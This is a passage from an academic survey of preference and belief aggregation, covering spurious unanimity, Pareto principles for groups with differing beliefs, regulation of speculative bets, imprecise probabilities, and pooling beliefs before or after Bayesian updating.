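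The argument has three premises. First, an observer who ranks one option above another should have a reason for doing so. Second, a preference is not in itself a reason. My taste for books does not entitle libraries to more public money. Third, the observer should not add values of his own, so his reasons must come from the members' reasons. In L those reasons conflict, and the observer has no principle for choosing between them. He can favour the bridge only by siding with one of the groups. Unlike the impossibility theorem, this argument counts against the Pareto principle even if the group need not be Bayesian.

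But the argument may rule out too much, because Mongin applies it even when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both want the bridge because each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin holds that this agreement has no authority either. Yet in many political compromises, each party accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. If a merged agent may ignore all such agreements, the Pareto principle hardly constrains it, even for the lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem.

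A narrower argument relies on the fact that beliefs can be mistaken in a way that tastes cannot. The cynics and the sentimentalists agree on all the facts, but the duellists each believe they have a 90% chance of winning, and they can't both be right. Most later proposals need only this argument.

### Consent and the lack of a neutral judge

The case for respecting spurious unanimity starts from consent. Each duellist knows that the other expects to win, and nobody has deceived or forced either of them. Someone who stops the duel overrides two competent adults in a matter that concerns only them. The loser may regret his choice, but he knew he was taking a risk. Autonomy also includes acting on one's own judgement of the facts. People would control little of their lives if they could choose their goals but someone else decided how to achieve them.

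A planner also has no neutral standpoint from which to call a belief wrong. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue against deferring to spurious unanimity, but they admit they know of no objective way to measure the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel next year. A planner who overrides two people's forecasts may only be adding a third opinion. If rational people can start from different prior probabilities, both duellists may have reasoned correctly from the evidence they had.

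One reply is that people's consent justifies permitting an act, whereas under the Pareto principle society must endorse it. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place. Mongin likewise distinguishes the Pareto principle, which is about what people prefer, from democratic sovereignty, which is about what they decide. If the people of L voted for the bridge, the vote could be a reason to build it even if their shared preference was not. Mongin (2008), in *Le libéralisme, deus ex machina de l'économie du bien-être*, also criticises Wolfelsperger's attempt to base the economics of Pareto improvements on philosophical liberalism.

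The distinction between permission and endorsement helps a government more than it helps a merged agent. A government can permit the duel without endorsing it, but a merged agent acts for both men, so it must either fight the duel or call it off against both their wishes.

A better reply to the worry about neutrality is that an observer can see that two beliefs conflict without knowing which is right. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, use this point to answer libertarians, who let people do as they like unless they harm others. Each man expects to gain 0.4 from the duel and his opponent to lose 4.4, so each is willing to impose a loss on the other that exceeds his own gain. Brunnermeier and colleagues call this an externality, although one of the three objects to using the word so broadly.

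This does not answer the argument from autonomy, because each man accepts the risk that his opponent expects to impose on him. Each can admit that one of them must be overconfident, be sure it is the other, and still want to go ahead. Whether the merged agent should respect spurious unanimity therefore depends on its purpose. It should if its purpose is to carry out the members' plans as they understand them. But if it is meant to make their lives go well, it needs to know whether the plans will work, and agreement based on opposite forecasts is poor evidence of that.

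### Agreement about the odds

In their 2004 paper on the duel, Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to lotteries, which are acts whose odds all members agree on. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the merged agent must be too. The duellists disagree about who will win, so this restricted principle does not apply to the duel.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that the restricted principle holds exactly when the merged agent's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs:

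p₀(E) = b₁p₁(E) + … + bₙpₙ(E) for every event E.

Here p₀ is the merged agent's probability, and bᵢ is member i's *belief weight*. The belief weights add up to 1. If none is negative, the formula is linear pooling.

The formula for beliefs is surprising, because the restricted principle applies only to acts whose probabilities nobody disputes. The proof has three steps.

First, suppose all members give an event E a probability of one half, and the merged agent prefers outcome x to outcome y. Every member is indifferent between "x if E, otherwise y" and "y if E, otherwise x". Both are lotteries, so the merged agent must be indifferent too. It must therefore also give E a probability of one half.

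Second, suppose each member considers two events E and F equally likely, but the members disagree about how likely. For example, Ann gives each event a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives each 0.1. By Lyapunov's theorem, there is an event G whose probability, for every member and for the merged agent, is exactly halfway between the probabilities of E and "not F". For both Ann and Bob, one of those probabilities is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, so both give G a probability of one half. By the first step, the merged agent does too, so it must also consider E and F equally likely. The members' probabilities for an event therefore determine the merged agent's.

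Third, Lyapunov's theorem also provides events whose probabilities lie at any proportion between those of two given events, not just halfway. The merged agent's probability must change in the same proportion as the members' probabilities, so it is a weighted sum of them. The weights add up to 1 because the members and the merged agent all give probability 1 to the event that something happens.

The theorem allows negative weights, and it allows one member to have all the weight. Stronger versions of the Pareto condition can make all the weights positive. The merged agent then values an act at

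Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ bⱼ EUᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is member i's utility weight and EUᵢⱼ is the act's expected utility according to member i's tastes and member j's beliefs. For the duel, these are the four numbers in the table above. With utility weights of 1 and belief weights of one half, the total is −4, so the merged agent calls off the duel. It would want the duel only if it sided overwhelmingly with one man. Even if it copied the first man's belief completely, it would have to weight his utility more than eleven times as heavily as his opponent's.

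The theorem allows a member's belief weight and utility weight to be set independently. A committee could adopt its best forecaster's probabilities and ignore that person's goals, or do the reverse. The theorem also doesn't imply that accurate forecasters should get larger belief weights. So a member's influence over the group's goals need not depend on how accurate their predictions are.

Gilboa and colleagues proved the theorem partly because they worried that a president elected by a narrow majority might cite the impossibility theorem as an excuse for ignoring everybody else. They argue that the excuse fails because the impossibility depends on requiring the group to respect spurious agreements. Without that requirement, the group can combine everyone's beliefs and tastes.

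### When members agree by coincidence

Members can also agree on a poor probability estimate. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it secretly and put it back. Most of the balls are black and the rest, say one in ten, are white. An observer then asks each person how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who drew white answers 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white, while a person who drew black answers 90%.

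Suppose both answer 10%. An observer who understands the set-up can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even. But any weighted average of their answers is still 10%.

The restricted Pareto principle gives the wrong result here. Both people are indifferent between winning a prize if the total is even and winning it with a 10% chance on a roulette wheel. They agree on all the probabilities, so the merged agent must be indifferent too, even though it knows the first option is certain to win. Mongin and Marcus Pivato later called this problem *complementary ignorance*.

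The problem disappears if the two people talk. When each hears that the other also said 10%, both realise they drew white and change their answer to 100%. Mongin conjectures that in more complicated cases no fixed number of such exchanges is always enough. The objection is therefore most serious when experts report to a planner separately, and less serious for members who have long debated openly with one another.

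Pivato and Tchouante add that a planner who knows the members' beliefs in full can avoid the mistake. The first person's belief rules out a black first ball and the second person's belief rules out a black second ball, so both balls were white. Someone who knows enough about the members' beliefs to apply the restricted Pareto principle therefore knows enough to combine their private information.

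Pivato and Tchouante instead rely on *almost-objective uncertainty*, which concerns events to which even people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probabilities. For example, suppose tomorrow's rainfall in metres is a number between 0 and 1. Two forecasters may disagree about whether it will be a wet day, but if their probability distributions are smooth, both will give a probability of about one tenth to each possible value of the tenth decimal digit. They will agree even more closely about the twentieth. Better information about the weather barely changes these probabilities, so the agreement doesn't result from members having different information. Henri Poincaré used the idea in 1912 to explain why we can assign probabilities to roulette results without knowing exactly how the wheel produces them.

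These digits can replace the lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem. For example, an act can have one outcome if a digit is 0, another if it is 1 or 2, a third if it is 3, 4 or 5, and a fourth if it is higher, which gives the outcomes chances of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Pivato and Tchouante apply the Pareto principle only to preferences about such acts in the limit, as the digits get further from the decimal point. They prove that the merged agent must then maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities but can hold any beliefs.

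A second axiom in the same paper covers choices between acts that have only two possible outcomes, where all members rank those outcomes the same way. If everyone maximises expected utility, this axiom requires the merged agent's belief to be a weighted average of the members' beliefs. In the urn example, this would give 10% again. But the two axioms are separate, so a designer can accept the first and reject the second.

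### Tests for a shared belief

Restricting the Pareto principle to acts whose probabilities everyone agrees on also excludes many agreements that don't seem spurious. Gilboa and colleagues describe Agnes, a computer scientist with an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs a venture capital fund, thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is risk neutral and will provide the $1 million in return for half the profit.

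Barry gains $5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails, so investing is worthwhile for him if the chance of success is above one in six. Agnes has nothing to lose. She and Barry disagree about the odds, but either could adopt the other's forecast and still want the deal.

*No-betting Pareto dominance* distinguishes this trade from the duel. One act dominates another in this sense if everyone the choice affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and if there is a single belief under which they would all prefer it. Nobody needs to hold that shared belief. The start-up meets the second condition because everyone would prefer the trade at any chance of success above 1/6. The duel fails it because the first man's chance of winning would have to be both above 5/6 and below 1/6.

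An observer can check the second condition without knowing anyone's beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues prove that it holds exactly when, however we weight the affected members' utilities, the weighted sum is higher under the new act in at least one state. The duel fails the condition because, with equal weights, the sum falls whoever wins. The start-up meets it because both Agnes and Barry gain if the company succeeds.

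Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a *belief-neutral criterion* for when a planner knows that some members have distorted beliefs, perhaps through overconfidence, but doesn't know which ones. The planner compares the members' total expected welfare under each member's belief and under every weighted average of those beliefs. An option is superior if its total is never lower than the alternative's and is sometimes higher. The criterion does not depend on which option the members actually want. With equal utility weights, calling off the duel is superior because the duel's total value is −4 under every belief. Funding the start-up is superior to not funding it.

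A second version of the belief-neutral criterion needs no utility weights. It counts an outcome as inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some feasible alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ between beliefs. The duel is inefficient if money can compensate the duellists. Under the first man's belief, for example, his opponent would do better to pay him to stay at home.

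Billot and Qu (2020), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, propose a *belief-proof Pareto condition*, which requires society to follow a unanimous preference only if it holds under every belief that society can consider reasonable. If these are the members' own beliefs and averages of them, the start-up passes because Agnes and Barry would both want it under all of them. The duel fails under either man's beliefs. Billot and Qu prove that the condition is equivalent to averaging the members' utilities and their beliefs separately. An agent that averages this way satisfies the condition because, if every member's tastes favour one act over another under every member's beliefs, each term in the double sum above is higher for that act, and so is the total.

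The table shows what each principle requires of a merged agent that must decide about the duel and the start-up.

| Principle | Duel | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ex ante Pareto | Prefer the duel | Prefer to fund it |
| Pareto for agreed probabilities (2004) | No requirement | No requirement |
| No-betting | No requirement | Prefer to fund it |
| Belief-neutral, equal utility weights | Prefer no duel | Prefer to fund it |
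| Belief-proof, with the beliefs above | No requirement | Prefer to fund it |
| Almost-objective uncertainty | No requirement | No requirement |

"No requirement" means only that the members' agreement about this act does not determine the merged agent's choice. If the merged agent averages the members' beliefs and utilities with positive weights, it will fund the start-up. Under the almost-objective approach, it can also refuse. If it had evidence that the company had only a 5% chance of success, it would expect Barry to lose $700,000 and Agnes to gain $250,000, and could reject the deal for that reason even though both members want it.

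The belief-neutral criterion is the only one in the table that rejects the duel. Another example shows how it differs from the no-betting test. The economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson argued about whether a pillow had a natural or an artificial filling, and each was 90% sure he was right. They agreed to bet $100 and cut the pillow open, with the winner paying $50 to replace it. Each expected to gain $35, although together they were certain to lose $50. Under the no-betting test, neither option dominates the other. Leaving the pillow alone cannot dominate the bet, because both men prefer to bet. Under the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights, the bet is inferior.

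The criterion is inconclusive if the sign of the total value depends on whose belief is right. Brunnermeier and colleagues vary the example so that Bob thinks the pillow probably contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would bring a benefit of $100. The bet's total value is then positive under Bob's belief and negative under Joe's. In such cases they advise the planner not to intervene.

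The tests also differ in which shared beliefs they allow. In another example from Gilboa and colleagues, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and are considering a joint investment. It would leave Abigail with 3 and Bart with 0 in the first state, Abigail with 0 and Bart with 3 in the second, and each with 4 in the third. Abigail is certain of the first state and Bart is certain of the second. The investment passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they considered all three states equally likely. But no average of their actual beliefs gives the third state any probability. Under any such average, the pair's total income falls from 4 to 3, so the belief-neutral criterion with equal weights favours not investing.

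Gilboa and colleagues defend their more permissive test by arguing that if one of two people must be wrong, both may be. But they acknowledge that any act the members want would pass the test if we added a far-fetched state in which the act brought everyone eternal bliss. Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, avoids this by requiring the shared belief to keep any probability on which the members all agree. Abigail and Bart's investment then fails, because both give the third state a probability of zero. The urn example counts against this solution, though, because the members there agree on a probability that is badly wrong.

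### Speculation in financial markets

Economists have used these tests mainly to study financial trade. Gilboa and colleagues compare two exchanges. In the first, Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so she trades her banana for his apple. In the second, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks the chance is one third, so they bet a dollar each on it. The standard economic model describes both exchanges with the same equations, because it treats "a dollar if oil is expensive" and "a dollar if oil is cheap" as two different goods. But unlike a difference in taste, Ann and Bill's disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong.

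This weakens a common argument for allowing trade in new financial assets, which is that only a complete set of markets guarantees that no further trade could make everyone better off. If all the further trades are bets, it is less clear why we should make them possible. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a bet between people whose wealth is otherwise certain always fails the no-betting test if none of them enjoys risk.

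Gilboa and colleagues cautiously suggest that regulators might use the test to audit large financial deals. The firms would list the possible states and what each firm would receive in each one, then name a single belief under which no party loses. The regulator would specify how much risk aversion each kind of institution should show. They find the case for such rules strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. The argument from consent is also weakest there, because the savers whose money is at risk have not agreed to the bet.

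Brunnermeier and colleagues analyse the harm from speculation in a model with two risk-averse traders. Suppose each has a wealth of 10 and utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. One gives some event a 75% chance and the other gives it 25%. If they can bet at even odds, each will stake 5. Whoever wins, one trader ends up with 15 and the other with 5, and their total utility is lower than if both had kept 10. Unlike the bet about the pillow, this one destroys nothing, but it exposes both traders to unnecessary risk.

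The usual objection to restricting betting is that it also prevents people from insuring themselves. The same model shows when this matters. Suppose that, before any trade, the first trader will have 5 if the event occurs and 15 if it does not, while the second will have the reverse. If they shared beliefs, they would use the asset to guarantee themselves 10 each, but when their beliefs differ, they trade past that point and bet. The table shows the results for different amounts of disagreement. With logarithmic utility, total utility rises and falls with the product of the two traders' wealth.

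| Probabilities the two traders give the event | Their wealth if the event occurs | Product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No trade allowed | 5 and 15 | 75 |
| 50% and 50% | 10 and 10 | 100 |
| 60% and 40% | 12 and 8 | 96 |
| 75% and 25% | 15 and 5 | 75 |
| 90% and 10% | 18 and 2 | 36 |

If the event doesn't occur, the two traders' wealth is swapped, so the products are the same. A ban on the asset therefore makes the traders worse off overall if they disagree less than 75–25, and better off if they disagree more. The 60–40 trade also passes the no-betting test, because both traders would want it if they shared a belief of 50%, but the 90–10 trade fails. A regulator who examines individual trades can therefore preserve some insurance that a ban on the asset would prevent, but must know what risks the parties already face. Qu warns that the stricter tests would disallow many more trades and might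 depress economic activity.

Another reply is that speculators give the market information. In a third version of Brunnermeier and colleagues' model, one of two traders can pay to find out whether they face risks that they could insure against. The other can infer the answer when that trader starts to buy or sell. If their beliefs are the same, the trader who pays receives only half the total benefit, and so might not buy information even when it is worth its cost to the pair. Disagreement increases the incentive to pay, because a trader who has insured against existing risks can bet more on a forecast. But the extra betting reduces the information's total value. Some speculation can therefore correct the shortage of information, but too much leads the trader to buy information that costs more than it is worth to the pair.

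The belief-neutral criterion can also justify a law that everyone opposes. Brunnermeier and colleagues imagine motorists who all know the overall accident rate, but who are each sure that accidents will happen only to others. No one wears a seat belt, and everyone would vote against a law requiring it. Yet under any motorist's beliefs, the law benefits motorists as a group if the inconvenience of wearing a belt is smaller than the average damage it prevents. Similarly, if banks agree on how often banks suffer losses but each expects to escape them, the criterion could justify rules that make banks hold capital against losses, even if every bank opposed them.

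## Groups that hold a set of probabilities instead of one

Ann and Bob gave rain exact probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, but few people could defend numbers that precise. Someone who knows little about tomorrow's weather may only be willing to put the chance of rain between 30% and 60%. If members hold ranges like this, their ranges can differ and still overlap, and a merged agent might use only the probabilities in the overlap.

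Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, modelled such people by dropping the axiom that an agent can compare any two acts. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where people know the chances, from uncertainty, where they don't. An agent with *Bewley preferences* has a utility function u and a set P of probability distributions that it considers plausible. It finds act f at least as good as act g exactly when

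Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) ≥ Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) for every p in P.

If f does better under some distributions in the set and g does better under others, the agent leaves them unranked. Suppose Ann's probabilities for R now range from 0.3 to 0.6. She prefers the bet "Ann's prize if R" to a 20% chance of her prize on a roulette wheel, and prefers a 70% chance on the wheel to the bet. She doesn't rank the bet against a 50% chance on the wheel.

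### What the Pareto principle requires of the group's set

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, applied the full Pareto principle to members and a merged agent with Bewley preferences. They assumed that each member has a pair of outcomes that only that member ranks, like Ann's and Bob's private prizes. They proved that the principle holds exactly when the merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its set P₀ satisfies

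P₀ ⊆ the intersection of Pᵢ over all members i with wᵢ > 0.

The merged agent may use only distributions that every member with positive weight considers plausible.

Suppose Bob's range for R is 0.5 to 0.8. Ann finds "Ann's prize if R" at least as good as a 0.3 chance of her prize, because she never puts R below 0.3. Bob gets nothing either way, so he is indifferent. The merged agent must therefore agree with Ann, so no probability in its set can be below 0.3. A comparison with a 0.6 chance shows that none can be above 0.6. Similar comparisons with Bob's prize show that they must all be between 0.5 and 0.8. The merged agent's probabilities for R must therefore lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

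Staying within the overlap is also sufficient. If both members prefer f to g under every probability they consider plausible, they both prefer f under every probability in the overlap. The weighted sum of their expected utilities is therefore also higher for f.

If Ann's range were 0.3 to 0.4 instead, the merged agent's probabilities would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.5. This is impossible, so one of the two members would have to get zero weight.

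Danan and colleagues use climate policy as an example. If the French government puts the probability of 4°C of warming under some policy at 10–50% and the British government puts it at 40–60%, the European Commission must use 40–50%.

Sets of probabilities avoid the original impossibility only if the members' own beliefs are imprecise. Danan and colleagues prove that if each member holds a single distribution, the Pareto principle forces the merged agent to hold a single one too, so the impossibility returns.

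### Whether the group should be more decisive than its members

Because the merged agent's set fits inside the set of every member with nonzero weight, its belief is at least as precise as any of theirs. It can also rank acts that no member ranks. For example, Ann's probability for R ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and Bob's from 0.5 to 0.8. The *split bet* gives Ann's prize if R occurs and Bob's prize if it doesn't. The *wheel* gives Ann's prize with a 40% chance, Bob's with a 30% chance, and otherwise nothing. Ann values the split bet at 0.3 to 0.6 and the wheel at 0.4, while Bob values the split bet at 0.2 to 0.5 and the wheel at 0.3, so neither ranks the two options. With equal weights, the merged agent prefers the split bet, because it values that bet at 1 whether or not R occurs and the wheel at only 0.7.

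Its confidence here is reasonable. Ann and Bob each hesitate because they might miss out, but the split bet always gives one of them a prize, so an agent that cares equally about both has no reason to hesitate.

The narrower belief is harder to justify. It makes sense if the members' ranges come from different pieces of sound evidence, which is one of the cases Danan and colleagues mention. If Ann's evidence rules out anything above 0.6 and Bob's rules out anything below 0.5, someone with both pieces of evidence should stay between 0.5 and 0.6. But if the ranges are only vague opinions, the rule makes the group more precise as its members move further apart, even though nobody has learned anything new about the weather. If the bottom of Bob's range rises from 0.5 to 0.59, the group's range shrinks to 0.59–0.6. If it rises to 0.6, the group must settle on exactly 0.6. At 0.61, the ranges no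 longer overlap, and somebody loses all their weight.

The rule also favors members with precise beliefs. If Ann insists on exactly 0.55 while Bob keeps his range, the merged agent must use 0.55. Danan and colleagues observe that any member with a single distribution either has no weight or imposes that distribution on everyone. Whether this is a good result depends on whether Ann is a careful forecaster or merely stubborn.

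For members whose sets don't overlap, Danan and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to acts that involve no conflict of tastes, meaning that all members' utilities for the possible outcomes are the same apart from scale and zero point. If Ann and Bob both want tickets to the same concert, and both prefer "tickets if R" to some spin of the wheel, their agreement isn't spurious, because it would survive if each adopted the other's beliefs. Under this restricted principle, every distribution in the merged agent's set must be a weighted average of distributions that members consider plausible. The European Commission can then use any probabilities between 10% and 60%, and could still do so if the French range were only 10–30%. If each member holds a single distribution and the merged agent adopts every average of them, it ranks acts by something close to the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier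 and colleagues.

Under this restriction, the merged agent can overrule Ann on a choice that affects only her. If it settles on a probability of 0.7 for R, it prefers "Ann's prize if R" to a 65% chance of her prize. Ann's probabilities for R never exceed 0.6, so she prefers the 65% chance, and Bob is indifferent.

### When some probabilities are more plausible than others

Bewley preferences treat every distribution in the set alike and ignore the rest. Most people would call some of the probabilities in their range likelier to be right than others. Nakamura studies a more general model, *variational Bewley preferences*, which José Heleno Faro proposed in 2015. Each agent has a function c that gives every distribution p a cost of zero or more, and finds f at least as good as g when

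Σₛ p(s) · u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σₛ p(s) · u(g(s)) for every p.

The agent tolerates a shortfall of up to c(p) if p turns out to be right. The most plausible distributions have c(p) = 0, so the agent tolerates no shortfall under them. The agent ignores any distribution for which c(p) is infinite. Bewley preferences are the case where c(p) is always either zero or infinite.

At least one distribution must have a cost of zero. If every cost were 0.01 or more, the agent would find a sure utility of 0.99 at least as good as a sure utility of 1.

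Nakamura proves that if the merged agent satisfies the Pareto principle and each member has a private pair of outcomes, its utility is again a weighted sum, and its cost function c₀ satisfies

c₀(p) ≥ wᵢ · cᵢ(p) for every member i and every p.

To see why, let p be the probability of R and suppose Ann's cost is (p − 0.5)², which is zero at her best guess of 0.5 and rises as p moves away from it. Suppose she can choose between an 11% chance of her prize and a 20% chance that she gets only if R occurs. The first option falls short of the second by 0.2p − 0.11. Her cost minus this shortfall is (p − 0.6)², which is never negative, so she finds the 11% chance at least as good. Bob is indifferent, so the merged agent must also find the 11% chance at least as good. At p = 0.6 the shortfall is 0.01 in Ann's utility and 0.01 · w_A in the merged agent's, so c₀(0.6) must be at least 0.01 · w_A, which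 is w_A times Ann's cost at 0.6. Other pairs of options give the same inequality at other probabilities.

Now suppose Bob's cost is (p − 0.51)². The merged agent's cost must be zero at some p, and by the inequality every member with positive weight must have zero cost at that p. Ann's cost is zero only at 0.5 and Bob's only at 0.51, so one of them gets no weight, even though Ann finds 0.51 almost as plausible as 0.5 (her cost there is 0.0001).

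As with exact probabilities, the violations are small. A merged agent that weights both members at 1 and uses 0.505 goes against a shared preference only when it expects to gain at most 0.00005 of a prize by doing so. But the result makes the overlap between ranges look fragile. Ann's 0.3–0.6 and Bob's 0.5–0.8 allowed a merged agent that respects their shared preferences only because both members treated every number in their range as equally good. If each has a favourite number, and the favourites differ, such an agent is no longer possible.

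Nakamura's merged agent fails even though it gives up a lot of rationality. Variational Bewley preferences can be intransitive, as Ann's are. She finds a 22% chance of her prize at least as good as an 11% chance plus a further 20% chance if R occurs, and she finds that package at least as good as a 40% chance if R occurs. At p = 0.6, the shortfall in each comparison is 0.01, which is the most she tolerates. But she does not find the 22% chance at least as good as the 40% chance if R occurs, because there the shortfall is 0.02. Nakamura shows that if the merged agent's preferences must be transitive, they become Bewley preferences again, with a set of distributions inside the overlap of the members' most plausible distributions.

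Spurious unanimity doesn't explain this result, because the argument never uses a case where tastes conflict. Nakamura proves that the inequality is equivalent to two modest requirements. The merged agent must follow unanimous preferences between sure outcomes, and it must defer to each member on acts that matter only to that member, such as choosing the colour of their own shirt. Keeping everybody's weight positive therefore requires letting the merged agent overrule people on some of their private affairs.

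The condition also appears in the theory of trade. Nakamura cites a 2008 result by Luca Rigotti, Chris Shannon and Tomasz Strzalecki that people with a complete version of these preferences can reach an efficient allocation without betting against each other exactly when they share a most plausible distribution.

### Members who withhold judgement

Under the restricted principle of Danan and colleagues, a merged agent may hold a single probability even when all its members hold the same wide range. If every member puts the probability of R between 0.2 and 0.8, the merged agent can assign it 0.8 and rank acts that every member thinks can't be ranked on the evidence. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* proposes a rule meant to prevent this. If no member finds X at least as good as Y, the merged agent must not either.

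Without restrictions, the rule is too strong. In the paper's example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to the first politician in state A and −70 in state B, and these values are swapped for the second. Both put the probability of state A between 0.2 and 0.8. The first expects to gain 10 from the reform if that probability is 0.8, and the second expects the same gain if it is 0.2. So neither finds the status quo at least as good as the reform, and the rule doesn't allow the merged agent to do so either. But the politicians' utilities under the reform add up to −40 in both states, so a merged agent that weights them equally prefers the status quo whatever it believes.

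The paper proves that this conflict arises for other weights too. If tastes are diverse, the merged agent can give positive weight to more than one member only if those members all hold the same single distribution; sharing a range of probabilities is not enough. The politicians share a range, but each withholds judgement because of a different probability in it, so the paper calls their agreement spurious.

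The rule is therefore limited to acts over which members' tastes don't conflict. It then requires that whenever we pick one distribution from each member's set, the merged agent's set contains some weighted average of the ones we picked.

Suppose the reform is now worth 30 to both politicians in state A and −70 in state B, so it is at least as good as the status quo only if A has a probability of at least 0.7. The first politician gives A a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the second between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither finds the reform at least as good as the status quo. A merged agent whose only probability for A was 0.8 would choose the reform. The rule excludes this agent, because we could pick 0.6 from the first politician's range and 0.3 from the second's, and no average of those reaches 0.8.

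For Ann and Bob, the three principles restrict the merged agent's range as follows.

| Ann's and Bob's ranges for R | Full Pareto principle | Pareto principle for shared tastes | Withheld-judgement rule for shared tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3–0.6 and 0.5–0.8 | Stay within 0.5–0.6 | Stay within 0.3–0.8 | Include all of 0.5–0.6 |
| 0.3–0.4 and 0.5–0.8 | Impossible with both weights positive | Stay within 0.3–0.8 | Include some number from 0.4 to 0.5 |

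The last two columns are always compatible. For example, the merged agent can average the lower ends of the members' ranges and, separately, the upper ends, which gives 0.4–0.7 in the first row. If all members hold the same set, the two principles together require the merged agent to hold exactly that set. This answers the complaint about false precision, at least for beliefs.

People can also be unsure of their tastes. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) gives each member a set of utility functions and considers only lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The unrestricted rule causes no problems in this setting. It holds exactly when, for every way of choosing one utility function from each member's set, the merged agent's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen functions.

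The difference is that the merged agent can add up the individuals' utility functions, but has to judge everyone's prospects with the same probability. Suppose Ines and Tomas each waver between a utility function that puts the orchard 1 above the fallow field and one that puts it 3 below. Neither finds the fallow field at least as good. The merged agent can add the two functions that favour the orchard, which puts it 2 above, so it withholds judgement as they do. The politicians' reasons for favouring the reform can't be added up in this way, because one politician favours it only if state A is likely and the other only if A is unlikely.

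### Weakening independence instead

Another option is to keep a complete ranking and relax independence. Zuber (2016), in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle*, assumes only that independence holds for lotteries with known chances and that an act with a better result in every state is better overall. Most standard models of ambiguity meet these conditions. Zuber proves that, with diverse tastes, the strong Pareto condition still requires all members to maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs, in line with the results that Pivato and Tchouante review.

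If Ann and Bob are cautious and value each act at its lowest expected utility, Ann values the split bet at 0.3 and the wheel at 0.4, while Bob values them at 0.2 and 0.3. Both choose the wheel. But with equal weights, the split bet is better for the merged agent in both states, because it gives a utility of 1 and the wheel gives 0.7. The conflict would remain if Ann and Bob held the same set of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

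We can write any act as a grid with a row for each member and a column for each state. The Pareto principle requires that the merged agent can evaluate each row first, by that member's own standards, and then combine the results. The condition about states requires that it can evaluate each column first. Zuber explains that together these requirements force the merged agent to add up the entries, which rules out caution.

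### Choosing between acts the group cannot rank

A merged agent with incomplete preferences still has to choose between options it can't rank. Suppose its probabilities for R range from 0.5 to 0.6, so it can't rank the bet "Ann's prize if R" against a 55% chance of her prize. If it treats unranked options as interchangeable, it might swap the bet for the 55% chance, and then swap that for a slightly worse version of the original bet. Bewley's model avoids such losses with an *inertia assumption*, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. But the outcome then depends on where the agent starts, and the heirs to a field may disagree about what counts as the status quo.

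Danan and colleagues instead complete the ranking by valuing each act at

α · (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) · (highest expected utility),

where α, between 0 and 1, measures caution. With α = 1 the merged agent values the bet at 0.5 and takes the 55% chance, and with α = 0 it values the bet at 0.6 and takes the bet. Danan and colleagues prove that any transitive way of completing the ranking, given a mild continuity condition, has this form, although α may vary from act to act.

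The completed ranking keeps every preference the merged agent already had, so it agrees with the members whenever they all firmly prefer the same act. It can't always match what they would choose when they are unsure. For example, cautious members choose the wheel over the split bet, but the merged agent prefers the split bet under every probability. A complete ranking also can't satisfy the withheld-judgement rule when every member leaves a pair of acts unranked, so *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* applies the rule only to the ranking before completion.

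Incomplete preferences therefore help a group only when its members' sets of probabilities overlap, and even then only with preferences that a member holds under every probability in their set. They don't help the duellists, whose probabilities don't overlap because each is 90% sure of winning.

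## Pooled beliefs and learning from evidence

A merged agent that gives up part of the Pareto principle can hold a single probability for each event, such as an average of its members' probabilities. When evidence arrives, it can either update that average or let its members update and then average their new probabilities. If these methods give different answers, the merged agent's belief depends on whether the averaging happens before or after the update.

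### An example with two forecasters

Ann gives a hypothesis H a probability of 0.8, and Bob gives it 0.2. They then see evidence E. Both think E had a 0.9 chance of appearing if H is true and a 0.3 chance if H is false. They agree about how strongly E supports H and differ only in their prior probabilities for H.

Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of H is the probability that H is true and E appears, divided by the probability of E. For Ann this is 0.72/0.78, or about 0.92. For Bob it is 0.18/0.42, or about 0.43.

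With equal belief weights, linear pooling gives H a probability of 0.5 before the evidence. Updating that probability on the evidence gives 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. But if Ann and Bob update first, the average of their new probabilities is 0.68.

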